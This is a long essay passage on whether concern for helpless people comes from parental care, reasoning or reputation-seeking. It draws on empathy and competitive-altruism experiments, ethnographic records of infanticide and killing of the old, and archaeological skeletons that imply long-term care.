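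The psychologist Daniel Batson studied concern for someone in need rather than cuteness. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes an experiment in which female students read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The students rated their concern for her from 1 to 7.

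| Kayla | Average concern |
|---|---|
| Student | 4.25 |
| Child | 5.42 |
| Adult dog | 5.22 |
| Puppy | 4.84 |

Readers felt the least concern for the student, though they thought she was the most like themselves. Batson concludes that concern depends on how much the victim resembles one's offspring rather than oneself. The adult dog doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it drew more concern than the puppy. Perhaps people think of any pet as a kind of child. Or perhaps readers were judging who could cope alone, and a 20-year-old with a broken leg can call a friend. Live Science's *Abused Puppies Get More Sympathy Than Adult Crime Victims* reports a similar result from 240 students who read about a brutal beating. They felt less for an adult in his thirties than for an infant, a puppy or a six-year-old dog.

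The primatologist Frans de Waal, commenting on Batson's essay, found the parental origin very plausible. But he argued that even if the mechanism came from parenting, its use on unrelated adults would still need some survival advantage, which kinship or reciprocity could supply. Batson replied that no such advantage is needed as long as selection against the wider use is weak. Helping a stranger's child now and then probably did our ancestors little harm, which supports Batson. Raising one for years is a much greater burden, and de Waal's demand for an explanation is harder to dismiss in that case.

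### Disabled adults, octopuses and posterity

The hypothesis explains concern for a small child in visible distress better than concern for adults. Some of the care that disabled adults receive is parental care that never ended, as with Eva Kittay and her daughter Sesha. *Why Care* observes that animals who look after sick companions are often mothers, and that they care for them as parents do, by carrying them or bringing food. In two experiments reported in *Tenderness and sympathy*, Lishner, Batson and Huss found that vulnerable people aroused tenderness even when nothing was wrong, while sympathy depended on whether the person was in need at the time. A response that began with injured or hungry children might therefore extend to an unrelated injured man who isn't childlike.

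But many disabled adults are neither childlike nor in distress. They may want a ramp, a job or a vote, and someone who responds to them as they would to an infant is likely to miss this. Parental feeling could explain why people want to look after them, but not why people would think they have a right to run their own lives.

Concern for animals that look nothing like babies is harder to explain as an extension of parental care. An octopus has no cheeks and does not cry, and few people want to cuddle one. Yet in 2022 the British Parliament included octopuses, crabs and lobsters in an animal welfare law, after scientists had reviewed the evidence that they can feel. A response to cute faces does not explain why legislators included these animals.

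In the definition that *Compassion* quotes, altruistic responding starts when someone perceives another's distress or need, and it excludes help that comes from social norms or strategy. Nobody can perceive the distress of a person who will live in three hundred years. Hamilton's rule doesn't rule out concern for such people, though. A descendant ten generations away has a relatedness of only about one in a thousand, but someone whose descendants each have two children will have about a thousand descendants in that generation, so their total relatedness is the same as in earlier generations. Selection could act on this only if our ancestors had regularly done things that affected their descendants centuries later, and for most of prehistory they probably had few ways to do so.

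### Reasoning and the expanding circle

These experiments measured responses to infants, not moral rules. A student who wants to hold a baby during the four seconds it is on a screen has not accepted a duty to feed it or to make her neighbours feed it. Moral rules apply even to people who feel nothing, and they determine who may blame those who break them. Two societies whose members respond identically to a crying infant could have opposite rules about which infants to raise. Most participants were students at American universities, who had already grown up with one set of rules.

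In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argued that moral rules widened mainly through reasoning. He accepted that humans inherited a narrow concern for their kin, their group and those who return favours. But people who live together have to defend their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they have to offer reasons that count everyone's interests in the same way. Once they do, limiting concern to the group begins to look as arbitrary as limiting it to oneself. If my pain counts because it hurts, then a foreigner's pain counts too, and so does an octopus's, if octopuses feel pain.

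Singer's account fits the octopus law and concern for posterity much better than parental feeling does. It also explains why moral concern widened late and to different extents in cultures that inherited the same instincts. But it has trouble explaining concern for C, who can produce nothing and cannot argue. A and B have to justify themselves only to those who can answer back. They can consistently agree to count only the interests of those who can help or harm others, which leaves C out. David Gauthier's careful reasoning led him to this position.

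Reasoning therefore seems to need some concern to start from. A father who feeds his helpless son already believes, in one case, that helplessness is a reason to help. He can then ask why another man's son should be different, and find no good answer. Someone who had never felt such concern for anyone could deny that helplessness is a reason to help without being inconsistent. Concern for the helpless may have begun with parental care and spread through argument, but this is hard to test because no human society has had one without the other.

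Batson's list of motives allows for such a combination. Besides altruism, which aims at another's welfare, he thinks people may be moved to uphold a principle such as justice for its own sake. A taxpayer who feels no tenderness for C could still, on principle, want him fed.

### Endorsing a by-product

Even if concern for strangers' children is misdirected parental care, it need not be a mistake on the part of the person who feels it. Biologists call care misdirected when it fails to spread the carer's genes, but few people make spreading their genes their aim in life. A kangaroo who lets the wrong joey into her pouch has apparently taken it for her own, whereas adoptive parents know whose child they have, as Bzeek did. Since his care did not depend on a false belief, learning its evolutionary origin would give him no reason to stop.

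The origin of concern for the helpless in parental care would not give someone who feels no such concern a reason to start. People also have to decide which of their inherited tendencies to keep. Someone who values her concern for helpless infants can notice that it weakens when a baby's face is thin or unusual, and make a point of picking that baby up.

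## Helping the helpless as a signal to observers: models and experiments

Frans de Waal argued that parental feeling would need some further advantage to spread to people outside the family. One possible advantage is that onlookers think well of those who help. In 1998 the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed that people compete to be generous because others choose generous partners, and he called this competitive altruism.

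### How help can pay without repayment

Suppose a woman gives C, the man who can produce nothing, food that is worth 2 units to her. C will never repay her, but a neighbour who wants someone to fish with sees her do it. He infers that she is generous or has food to spare, either of which would make her a better partner. If a good partnership is worth 10 units to her, and being seen to help raises her chance of getting one by 0.3, then being seen feeding C gains her 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, more than the 2 she gave up. If onlookers notice only half the time, she gains 1.5 on average and does better to keep the food. She breaks even when they notice two times in three.

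The neighbour chooses her for his own benefit, so nobody has to enforce a norm of feeding C. Under indirect reciprocity, he would have to give something up to reward her. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) point out in *The benefits of being seen to help others* that researchers often confuse the two mechanisms.

The neighbour still has to worry that a cheat could feed C too. Suppose partners soon catch a cheat and drop him, so that being chosen is worth only 5 to him. Feeding C would then bring him 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, less than it costs him, so he doesn't do it, and the neighbour is right to trust those who do. If cheats gained as much as honest people, everyone would feed C and the neighbour would learn nothing from it. This is the logic of costly signalling. Roberts and colleagues stress that cost alone doesn't keep a signal honest, and that honest and dishonest people must also gain different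 amounts by sending it. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) modelled helping as a signal of quality, with an equilibrium in which only high-quality people help.

### Why help someone who cannot repay

Feeding C may impress the neighbour more than feeding a strong young fisherman would, because C can't return the favour and so nobody can mistake the act for a trade. The fisherman could return it, so the neighbour couldn't tell whether feeding him was a kindness or a trade.

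People seem to give more credit for gifts that leave less room for exchange. In *Maimonides' Ladder*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found that participants judged a gift more charitable when donor and recipient did not know each other's identity than when the donor knew who would receive it. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the experiment varied who knew whom, not whether the recipient could repay.

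A clearer signal also doesn't always make feeding C the better choice for the woman. Suppose feeding the fisherman raises her chance of a partnership by only 0.2, because it looks like a trade, but half the time he repays her with food worth 3. She gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 from feeding him and 3 from feeding C. If she has enough food for one of them and cares only about herself, she feeds the fisherman.

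Competition for partners may even direct generosity away from the helpless and toward those who can choose between partners. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, let two chimpanzees offer grapes to a third, who could accept only one of the offers. The probability that a chimpanzee's last offer in a session was higher than its first was 0.57 with a rival and 0.37 without one, though total offers were no higher with a rival.

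Onlookers may also dislike generosity that extends to too many people. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) suggests that a group in conflict with another may not want a member who helps both sides alike.

### Experiments on partner choice and status

In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (2007), Barclay and Willer tested whether people give more when they are competing to be chosen. Two players could each put up to $10 into a pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally between them. A newcomer then played with one of the two. Depending on the version of the experiment, the newcomer knew nothing about the earlier gifts and was paired at random, knew about them but was still paired at random, or knew about them and chose her partner. The first two players gave more when the newcomer could choose than in either of the other versions,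 so visibility alone did not explain their generosity. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues report that a later study with a similar design found the effect in eight-year-olds but not in five-year-olds.

In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) failed to replicate the result with 2,253 people recruited online. Some participants could spend up to 45 cents of their own money to help a stranger whom another player had short-changed. The stranger took no further part, so his position was closer to C's than that of the players in the earlier experiment. Participants gave about 5 cents more if a future partner would learn of it, and about 8 cents more if the partner would also choose between them and a rival. The 3-cent difference could easily have been due to chance.

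Choosers preferred generous partners, picking the bigger giver in 63 of the 65 cases where two candidates had given different amounts. Competing to give more would therefore have worked, but the reward for being chosen may have been too small to motivate it. In the 2007 experiment, a chosen player received new money to play with, whereas here he received only what his partner decided to send. About a third of the helpers also misunderstood at least one question about the incentives, though excluding them did not change the result. Other evidence favours the original finding. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, players cooperated more when others could select them as partners.

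Generosity can also bring status. Hardy and Van Vugt put 66 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 pence to keep or pay into a group fund. The researchers doubled the fund and shared it equally, so contributors got back two thirds of what they paid in. Half the groups then saw what each member had contributed. In those groups, members who contributed more received higher status ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and 82 per cent of members chose their group's biggest contributor as leader. In the other groups, 36 per cent did, about what chance would produce. The biggest contributors earned about 146 pence on average, while the others earned 166.

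In a second experiment, 150 students took money from a shared fund, and those who took least were the most popular as future partners, scoring 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for those who took most. But in these experiments, the people who admired generous participants had profited from their generosity, so they may simply have been grateful. Someone who feeds C would not earn such gratitude from C's neighbours unless the neighbours also benefited.

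### Donors and hunters

Charity donors usually help people who can do nothing for them in return. In *Competitive helping in online giving* (2015), Raihani and Smith studied 2,561 fundraising pages for the 2014 London Marathon, where donors could see earlier gifts. Strangers rated the runners' attractiveness from their photographs. After somebody made a large donation, men usually gave about £10 more than earlier male donors had. They gave about £38 more when the large donation came from another man and the runner was an attractive woman. Women showed no comparable response to attractive male runners.

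The male donors seem to have been competing for the runner's attention, and the people the charity helped benefited incidentally. But the researchers did not assign the large gifts at random, could infer the sex of fewer than half of the donors, and did not measure whether the men gained anything. *Kill them with kindness* notes that experiments on competitive altruism have mostly studied men and conspicuous giving, and that the results for women are mixed.

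In small societies, generous people seem to gain. Among the Ache of Paraguay, hunters who share more also receive more food in hard times, according to *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour*. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* reports that good hunters who share have more profitable relationships than those who don't. *Multiple Reputations* cites similar findings that the Hadza of Tanzania and the Quechua of Peru cooperate more with people known to be generous.

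These findings fit signalling, but they also fit ordinary reciprocity. A family that ate a hunter's meat last month may be returning the favour, and nearly everyone who shares the meat can give something back. Torch fishing in Micronesia is harder to explain as an exchange. Hardy and Van Vugt describe men who fish this way even when other methods are more efficient, apparently because it lets everyone see how skilled and hardworking they are. This shows that people will give up efficiency to display good qualities, but it doesn't show that they will help the weak for the same reason.

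### What onlookers reward

A giver who wants a good reputation cares about the gift's effect on the recipient only as far as onlookers notice it. *The Sacrifice Halo* (Nemirow, 2022) reports eleven studies on what people admire in altruists. In one, participants thought more highly of volunteers who had worked more hours and of those who had fed more families. In another, participants gave credit for spending more time to volunteers but not to employees competing for a workplace award. They apparently took a volunteer's sacrifice as evidence of a warm character.

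Observers praised donors for giving but gave them little extra praise for choosing an effective charity, and noticed the difference only when they saw the donors side by side. Donors therefore gain little reputation by checking whether their gifts work. They attend more to effectiveness when they are helping themselves or their families, so they can evidently judge it. A carer who wanted only to be admired might spend hours at C's bedside without asking what he needed.

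Onlookers can become more demanding, though. Participants thought less of a donor who had known about a more effective charity and ignored it. Signalling could therefore lead to useful help or wasteful displays, depending on whether a community compares results.

### When nobody is looking

Signalling gives people a reason to care for C where someone worth impressing can see them, and no reason anywhere else. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, modelled how the freedom to change partners affects help that nobody sees. Suppose a woman's fishing partner falls ill. The partnership is worth 10 to her, and for 2 units she can raise the chance that he recovers by 0.3. If *f* is her chance of finding an equally good replacement, helping him in secret is worth

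0.3 × 10 × (1 − *f*)

If she could never replace him, this is 3, so she helps. If she has an even chance of replacing him, it is 1.5, so she doesn't. But if others are watching and would refuse to work with someone who abandoned a partner, helping is easily the better choice for her.

Partner choice can therefore make people kinder in public and more callous in private. This is worst for those who need the most help, because they are the least promising partners. C has never been anyone's partner, so nobody has this kind of reason to help him in secret. If signalling were the only source of concern, he would be safest in a busy village and in most danger in an institution without visitors.

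However, people also help in secret. In the online experiment, participants gave the short-changed stranger an average of 16 cents across all three versions, which implies roughly 11 cents when no future partner would find out. In Hardy and Van Vugt's first experiment, students contributed 57 pence in the second round when nobody could see and 68 pence when the group could. In both experiments people gave more when observed, but most of the giving didn't depend on observation.

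Defenders of signalling often answer that human feelings evolved where secrets tended to get out, so people behave as if somebody may be watching. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because public and secret giving would both count in its favour. Some donors deliberately hide their gifts, and Raihani and Smith suggest a self-interested motive, since others sometimes shun or punish conspicuously generous people. That motive doesn't explain help that is both hidden and very demanding. Mohamed Bzeek had been fostering for more than 25 years before the newspaper profile, and few people would have known whether he stayed beside the girl at night.

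### Whether onlookers must already care

The woman gains by feeding C only if her neighbour thinks well of her for it. In a village that considered the food wasted, feeding him could lower her chance of a partnership. If she only wanted to show that she had plenty, she could burn the food instead. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that signalling theory does not predict whether people will signal by helping or by wasting resources. They suggest that helpful signals may have developed from behaviour that was not originally meant to impress anyone. On this account, onlookers noticed that people who were already kind made good partners, which made it useful to look kind, and signalling then spread a concern that some people already had.

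Signalling theorists can reply that the onlookers need not care about C. A selfish fisherman wants a partner who won't cheat him, and he may have noticed that people who feed C tend to keep their word. The online experiment by Batistoni and colleagues supports this. Each chosen player received three times whatever the partner sent and could keep all of it. Players who had given more to the stranger returned a larger share to the partner, and partners had trusted them with more money.

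If this reply is right, a few sympathetic people could be enough to start the custom of feeding C. Suppose one person in ten feeds C out of sympathy, and that sympathetic people keep nine bargains in ten while everyone else keeps six. If a partnership is worth 10 when the partner keeps the bargain and nothing otherwise, a selfish fisherman gains 3 on average by choosing someone who feeds C over someone who doesn't. Others will then start feeding C in order to be chosen. Once there are three imitators for every sympathetic person, those who feed C keep only 6.75 bargains in ten on average, and the fisherman's gain falls to 0.75. As the custom spreads, it could therefore lose much of its value as evidence, and he would have to look for a larger sacrifice that imitators would not make.

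The reply also assumes that people who are kind to the helpless are more honest with their equals. Gauthier's ideal bargainers would keep every agreement and feed nobody who couldn't contribute. Among such people, neglecting C would not be a sign of dishonesty, and the fisherman would have no reason to prefer the woman who fed C. In humans, kindness and honesty may go together because both draw on sympathy, which could have come from parental care. They may also go together because people learn in childhood that decent people do both. Eggers similarly objected that cruelty marks someone as a rule-breaker only in a society that already condemns it. The online experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its participants were mostly Western adults.

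## Infanticide, killing of the old and care of the disabled in the historical record

Nearly everyone in the experiments on helping grew up in a society that forbids killing newborns and gives disabled people some legal protection. Many societies have had different rules. In some, people killed infants or old parents with their neighbours' approval. In others, and sometimes in the same ones, people fed and carried companions who could give little or nothing back. All these societies depended on cooperation for food and raising children, so the differences between them are evidence about whether cooperation alone produces concern for the helpless.

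### When people have killed infants

In 1984 the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson published a survey of infanticide in 60 societies around the world, based on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. Ethnographers mentioned infanticide in 39 of the societies and, for 35, recorded the circumstances in which people thought it acceptable. Of the 112 circumstances Daly and Wilson counted, about half concerned a family without the means to raise the child, for instance because the mother had twins, had given birth too soon after the last child, or had no husband to help her. About a fifth concerned doubtful paternity, usually adultery. Another fifth concerned infants who were deformed or very ill, a reason people accepted in 21 of the 35 societies.

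Daly and Wilson had predicted this pattern from natural selection, by reasoning related to Hamilton's rule. Suppose a woman gives birth while still nursing a two-year-old. If she tries to raise both, each has a 40 per cent chance of growing up, so she can expect 0.8 surviving children. If she gives up the newborn, the older child's chance rises to 75 per cent, and in two years she can have another baby with a 60 per cent chance, so she can expect 1.35. A woman who loved both children and cared nothing about spreading her genes could make the same calculation. The pattern therefore shows which infants were in danger but reveals very little about what their mothers felt.

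Daly and Wilson, in *Killing Children*, point out that ethnographers usually describe the circumstances that make infanticide legitimate but seldom record how often it happens. Even an accepted reason may lead to few deaths. Roughly one delivery in 80 produces twins, so if every family killed one of each pair, only about one baby in 80 would die for this reason. Parents may also spare a baby whose killing their society would accept. Brewis, in *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide*, notes that women who give birth alone have more freedom to decide whether a baby counts as defective, and that outsiders rarely see the act or hear about it from the parents.

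Stories about infanticide can also be far more common than first-hand accounts. *A participatory systematic review on human rights* covers research on the birth of children with albinism in sub-Saharan Africa, and infanticide comes up in 46 per cent of its sources. But only two of the 134 mothers whose own accounts the reviewers examined reported direct violence or a threat of it against the infant. In one case somebody kidnapped the child and cut off a finger, and in the other a birth attendant asked the grandmother what to do with the baby. This doesn't prove that killings are rare, since a mother who had killed her child would probably not volunteer for an interview.

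The best evidence on rates comes from researchers who asked people about every birth and death they could remember. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado did this with the Ache, who lived by hunting and gathering in the forests of Paraguay until the 1970s. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) reports their finding that, in the forest period, 14 per cent of boys and 23 per cent of girls died by infanticide or other homicide before the age of ten. Such killings were the most common cause of death among infants not yet weaned. Quillette's *The Tragedy of the Unwanted Child* (2018) reports that the victims included children who were ill or deformed, or who had lost their fathers or both parents.

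Ache adults were much less likely than children to be killed by their own companions. Of 87 deaths of males aged 15 to 54 in the same period, Hill and Hurtado attributed only one, that of a teenager, to a killing by a member of his own band. Hobbes would have expected this, because a grown hunter could fight back and his death would deprive the band of meat, while a fatherless baby could neither retaliate nor contribute for years.

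Other foragers killed far fewer children. The demographer Nancy Howell collected the birth histories of !Kung women in the Kalahari and found six infanticides in 500 births. Her figure leaves out older children, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for the Ache, but that omission can't explain such a wide gap. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007) compared eight groups of foragers and small-scale farmers, and attributed 17 per cent of infant and child deaths to violence of all kinds. Without the Ache and the Hiwi, another South American people, the figure falls to 5 per cent.

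Kimbrough and colleagues also cite much higher estimates of infanticide, from 15 to 50 per cent of births among modern foragers. Some of these estimates are indirect, inferred for example from a surplus of males or from the assumption that foragers must have limited their population somehow.

Infanticide accounted for a minority of child deaths, and disease probably caused most of them. In *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, Volk and Atkinson (2013) collected mortality rates for 20 groups of hunter-gatherers and 43 historical populations. On average, about 27 per cent of infants died in their first year and 47.5 per cent of children died before puberty. Sickly newborns whose parents let them die often had a poor chance of surviving anyway.

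Cooperation may have put some infants in greater danger. Ache hunters shared their meat with the whole band, so everybody had a stake in how many children the band raised. Kimbrough and colleagues argue that elders, who were often nearby during births, had reason to target children who were harder to provide for, such as orphans and those born weak or premature. They also suggest that elders killed the babies of violent men, which gradually made the species gentler, but they admit that the evidence for this is largely circumstantial. The simpler argument about shared meat is more convincing, and it raises the same problem as the fishermen who would have to feed a third man from their catch.

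### Killing and abandoning the old

In *The Role of the Aged in Primitive Society* (1945), Leo Simmons compared the treatment of old people in 71 societies. He found that people nearly everywhere gave the old some respect but also recognised a final stage of life in which a person could no longer do anything useful. Simmons later collected names for this stage, including "the sleeping period" and "the already dead".

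The anthropologist Anthony Glascock centred his surveys on the distinction between old people who were still active and those who had become decrepit. In about half of the 41 societies for which he found enough information, people hastened the deaths of some of the old by killing them, abandoning them, or withholding food and care. Most of these societies also supported other old people. Treatment depended on whether a person was still active, so a woman could lose her protection within a few months of an illness.

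The Union of International Associations' encyclopedia of world problems gives lower figures, from an unnamed comparison of some 95 societies. People killed the infirm old in 13 of them and abandoned them in 9. The figures probably differ because Glascock counted neglect and left out societies on which he had too little information.

The threat that sustains support for the old in the pension game could also sustain a rule that support ends when a person can no longer walk, so a society could both support its old people and kill them. The young who follow such a rule know that it will one day apply to them, which is not true of a rule about people born disabled. Some may even have preferred it. Ethnographers in the Arctic described old people who asked their children to end their lives, though it is hard to know how freely anyone makes such a request when the family is hungry.

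Old people were also safer when they had something to withhold. Anthropologists describe reverence for the old as strongest in societies between the traditional and the modern. In settled farming villages, a father often controls the land his sons hope to inherit. A forager who can no longer keep up has nothing comparable to withhold. An Ache man told Hill and Hurtado that he used to kill old women, including his own aunts. Old men were expected to walk away from the camp and not come back.

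Owning property does not always protect old people, since their heirs may want to inherit it sooner. In parts of southern Tamil Nadu, India, some families have killed old or bedridden relatives by a method called *thalaikoothal*. They give the person a long oil bath, usually early in the morning, and then many glasses of tender coconut water. This causes a chill, fever or kidney failure, and the person dies within a day or two. Relatives may come to say goodbye beforehand. In 2010 an 80-year-old man in Virudhunagar district overheard his family planning to kill him this way and discussing how to divide his land, and fled to other relatives.

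Thalaikoothal is illegal, but families can easily pass it off as a natural death, and doctors seldom examine the body of someone very old. Nobody knows how common it is. Some families say they are ending a parent's suffering, while others plainly want to be rid of the expense. An outsider can't tell from the ritual alone whether the oil bath and the farewells express affection or make the killing easier to hide.

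### Sparta and the Scandinavian cliffs

The most famous story of infanticide comes from the Greek writer Plutarch, who wrote around 100 CE that Spartan elders used to inspect each newborn and send the weak and deformed ones to die at a place near Mount Taygetus. He attributed the custom to Lycurgus, a lawgiver who, if he existed, lived many centuries earlier. Writers on disability have often repeated the story as if it described ordinary Greek behaviour.

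Sneed (2021), in *Disability and Infanticide in Ancient Greece*, argues that Plutarch, Plato and Aristotle tell us little about what Greeks actually did. Plato was describing an imaginary city. Aristotle recommended a law against raising deformed children, and he would have had less reason to recommend it if Greek parents were already getting rid of them. Plutarch himself wrote a biography of Agesilaus, who was lame in one leg and became king of Sparta.

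Sneed also finds evidence that parents, midwives and physicians went to great lengths to help infants born with impairments. She told *Archaeology* ("Did the Ancient Greeks Practice Infanticide?", 2021) about one infant who needed a good deal of care and received it until death. Some infant graves contain small ceramic bottles with spouts, and she suggests that these children may have had cleft palates, which would have made it hard for them to suck.

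She concluded that there was plenty of evidence that Greeks spared disabled infants and none that they killed them. This is a good reason to drop the claim that Greeks routinely killed disabled babies, but a weaker reason to think they never did, because a baby left on a hillside would not have been buried with a feeding bottle. Greeks certainly abandoned some infants for other reasons, such as poverty, and strangers raised some of them, often as slaves.

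Physical evidence of infanticide is rare, but archaeologists found the bones of nearly a hundred newborns in a sewer beneath a Roman-era bathhouse at Ashkelon, in Israel. Almost all had died within a day or so of birth, whereas natural deaths would have been spread over a wider range of ages. Researchers later determined the sex of 19 from DNA, and 14 were boys. Nothing suggests that these infants were disabled. Some archaeologists think they were the unwanted children of prostitutes who worked at the baths.

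National Geographic's *Did the ancient Romans really abandon people with disabilities?* describes the remains of six people from the Roman world, found in a cistern where they had apparently fled from an earthquake. One was a disabled adult, and the researchers suggest that another may have been helping that person escape. This is only a guess, since people who fled to the same shelter would die close together even if they weren't helping one another.

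The evidence that old Scandinavians threw themselves off cliffs, or that their families pushed them, is even weaker. It comes mainly from *Gautreks saga*, a medieval Icelandic tale that is partly a comedy about misers. In it, a king lost in the forest stays with a family so stingy that its members jump off the "family cliff" whenever they suffer a loss, to avoid seeing their wealth decline. One couple jumps because a sparrow has eaten a grain of their corn. After a Swedish scholar published the saga in the seventeenth century, antiquarians and villagers began to identify particular cliffs as the sites of such deaths. Historians have found no good evidence that the custom ever existed.

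Japan has a similar legend about sons who carried their aged mothers up a mountain and left them there, and historians doubt that this was ever common either. In many versions of such tales, from both Europe and Asia, a son hides his father instead, and the old man's wisdom later saves the kingdom. People seem to have told these tales to teach respect for the old, so they are poor evidence that people killed their parents, though they suggest fairly strongly that the idea disturbed people.

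### Skeletons that imply care

Some ancient people lived for years with injuries or diseases that would probably have killed them without help from others. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* reports that the archaeologist Lorna Tilley listed 38 such cases, the oldest from 1.77 million years ago. She considered them a tiny fraction of the thousands of published skeletons that show survival with a serious condition.

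| Skeleton | Where and when | Condition | Help that others probably gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man | Iraqi Kurdistan, about 50,000 years ago | Withered right arm with its lower part missing, a limp, probably blind in one eye and hard of hearing | Food and protection while he healed, and some help afterwards |
| Romito 2, a teenager | Southern Italy, about 12,000 years ago | Severe dwarfism, with elbows that would not straighten | A slower pace on journeys and a share of food |
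| Man Bac 9, a young man | Northern Vietnam, about 4,000 years ago | Paralysed from at least the waist down, with very limited use of his arms | Feeding, washing and turning, for about ten years |
| Cova Negra child, a Neanderthal | Eastern Spain, date unknown | Probable Down syndrome, severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo | Extra feeding, carrying and watching, for at least six years |

Tilley developed a four-step method for inferring care from bones, and she and Marc Oxenham applied this kind of reasoning to Man Bac 9. The researcher begins by diagnosing the condition and describing how the person's community lived. Man Bac 9 had fused vertebrae in his neck, his limb bones were thin from years of disuse, and he lived among people who fished, hunted and kept some animals. Next, the researcher uses modern medical knowledge to work out what such a person could not do. Man Bac 9 could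 not have walked, fetched food or kept himself clean. The researcher then estimates what help he needed to live as long as he did. People with his kind of paralysis soon develop sores and infections unless somebody moves and washes them regularly, so he must have had help nearly every day. Finally, the researcher asks what this care implies about the community and the man himself.

Each inference depends on the one before and adds some doubt. The need for daily nursing follows fairly directly from the diagnosis, but Tilley's inferences about the group's values, or about Man Bac 9's own will to live, are much more speculative.

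Katherine Dettwyler had already questioned such reasoning in a 1991 paper on whether ancient bones can provide evidence of compassion. She pointed out that no community consists mainly of self-sufficient people. Children, the sick and women in late pregnancy all depend on others for a time, so a disabled person's needs were less unusual than archaeologists assumed. Disabled people also work. Shanidar 1 could have watched children, scraped hides with his good hand or tended a fire, and Romito 2 could have gathered plants. People may also have kept someone alive out of duty or fear of a spirit, or have fed him and mocked him every day, and his skeleton wouldn't show the difference.

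David DeGusta added that some of the supposed evidence of care doesn't even show that the individual received help. Wild monkeys and apes sometimes survive broken limbs and the loss of most of their teeth, though their companions don't prepare food for them. This is a strong objection to inferring care from a toothless jaw or a healed fracture. It hardly applies to Man Bac 9, since no ape could survive ten years of near-total paralysis alone.

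If Dettwyler is right about Shanidar 1 and Romito 2, neither clearly counts as a being who could not reciprocate. A severely disabled child is a better test. In *The child who lived*, Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) describe a fragment of an ear bone they found among animal remains from a 1989 excavation at Cova Negra. It came from a disturbed layer, so the fossil's age is unknown. A statistical comparison of its inner ear shape with those of Neanderthals and modern humans classed it as Neanderthal with a probability of 94 per cent.

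Several parts of the child's inner ear were malformed in ways that would have caused deafness and disabling vertigo. Conde-Valverde and colleagues ruled out five other syndromes and found that only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations. Children with Down syndrome usually have weak muscles, so they have trouble sucking as infants and learn to walk late. Since the group moved often, Conde-Valverde and colleagues think that one woman could not have carried, fed and watched such a child for six years while also doing her other work, and they infer that others helped her.

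They support this with a chimpanzee that had a similar disability and lived for 23 months in the wild. Its older sister helped look after it until she had an infant of her own. Its mother could not manage alone, and it died. They also cite five infants with Down syndrome from prehistoric human sites, none of whom lived past 16 months. People had buried some of these infants carefully, with beads, bronze rings or shells, so an early death did not mean that people thought them worthless.

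The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single bone. Down syndrome varies greatly in severity, and children who had it lived only nine years on average as late as 1929. A Neanderthal who lived to six may have had a mild form and an unusually capable mother.

Conde-Valverde and colleagues also discuss what the case implies about motives. If the group cared for the sick only in exchange for later help, it would not have cared for this child, who could not help anyone in return. But the helpers may have expected the mother to return the help. An aunt who carried the child for an afternoon, for example, would have freed the mother to gather food, and the mother could have done the same for her later. Kittay called this arrangement *doulia*, and it can work among selfish people as long as the mother is determined to keep the child. The case is therefore good evidence of parental devotion,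 but weaker evidence that anyone else cared about the child for its own sake.

Relatives may also have cared for the other three. Romito 2 was buried in what looks like an embrace with an older woman, who may have been a relative. Nobody knows who washed Man Bac 9. Showing that unrelated people had looked after someone like him would take DNA from a whole cemetery and a good deal of luck.

All these skeletons also come from people who survived long enough for their condition to show in the bones. If a community killed nine in ten of its disabled newborns and raised the tenth with great tenderness, archaeologists would probably find only the tenth. Infant bones decay quickly, and a smothered newborn usually looks just like one who died of fever. The skeletons are therefore evidence that some people gave years of care, but not of how many others refused it.

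### Feeding the sick among living foragers

Anthropologists can observe who feeds disabled people, which archaeologists have to infer. Lawrence Sugiyama recorded the injuries and illnesses of the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Many had been unable to find food for weeks at a time, and he concluded that a good number would have died if others had not fed them. Since most people in such societies are incapacitated at some point, feeding the sick and injured works as a kind of insurance.

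*Social Structure Facilitated the Evolution of Care-giving* treats giving meat to a sick hunter as indirect reciprocity, since the meat may come from people other than those he fed. Other kinds of care stay closer to the family. The BaYaka of the Congo Basin, for example, share knowledge of medicinal plants with their kin, but not widely with others.

Another reason, given in Anthropology News, is that a neighbour kept alive now can help later. The woman in Barclay's model had the same reason for helping her sick fishing partner. It doesn't apply to someone who will never be able to help.

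Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) found in *It's a Wonderful Life* that Ache invalids who had shared generously got more food in hard times, and from more people, than those who had shared less. The amounts depended partly on ability, since a poor hunter has less to share however generous he is. A person who had never been able to hunt or gather would have had no record of sharing and would have depended on relatives.

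These studies support the insurance argument for helping people who become disabled later in life, but they are less informative about lifelong disability. Anthropologists had few Ache with lifelong disabilities to observe, at least partly because parents and neighbours had killed infants with visible defects.

### Scarcity and custom

Many writers excuse the killings by pointing to hunger, and they are partly right. Glascock found that the societies that hastened the deaths of the old tended to live in harsh places, such as deserts and tundra, and to have simple economies. A family that moves camp every few weeks can't easily carry a newborn, a toddler and a grandmother.

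Resources also seem to affect which children parents favour today. In American studies by Daphne Bugental and colleagues, parents with few resources invested more in their healthy children than in those at high medical risk, while parents with more resources did the opposite. The studies compared different families, so other differences between the families could explain part of the result. But the result is what we would expect if poor parents also cared about their frail children and lacked the resources to act on it.

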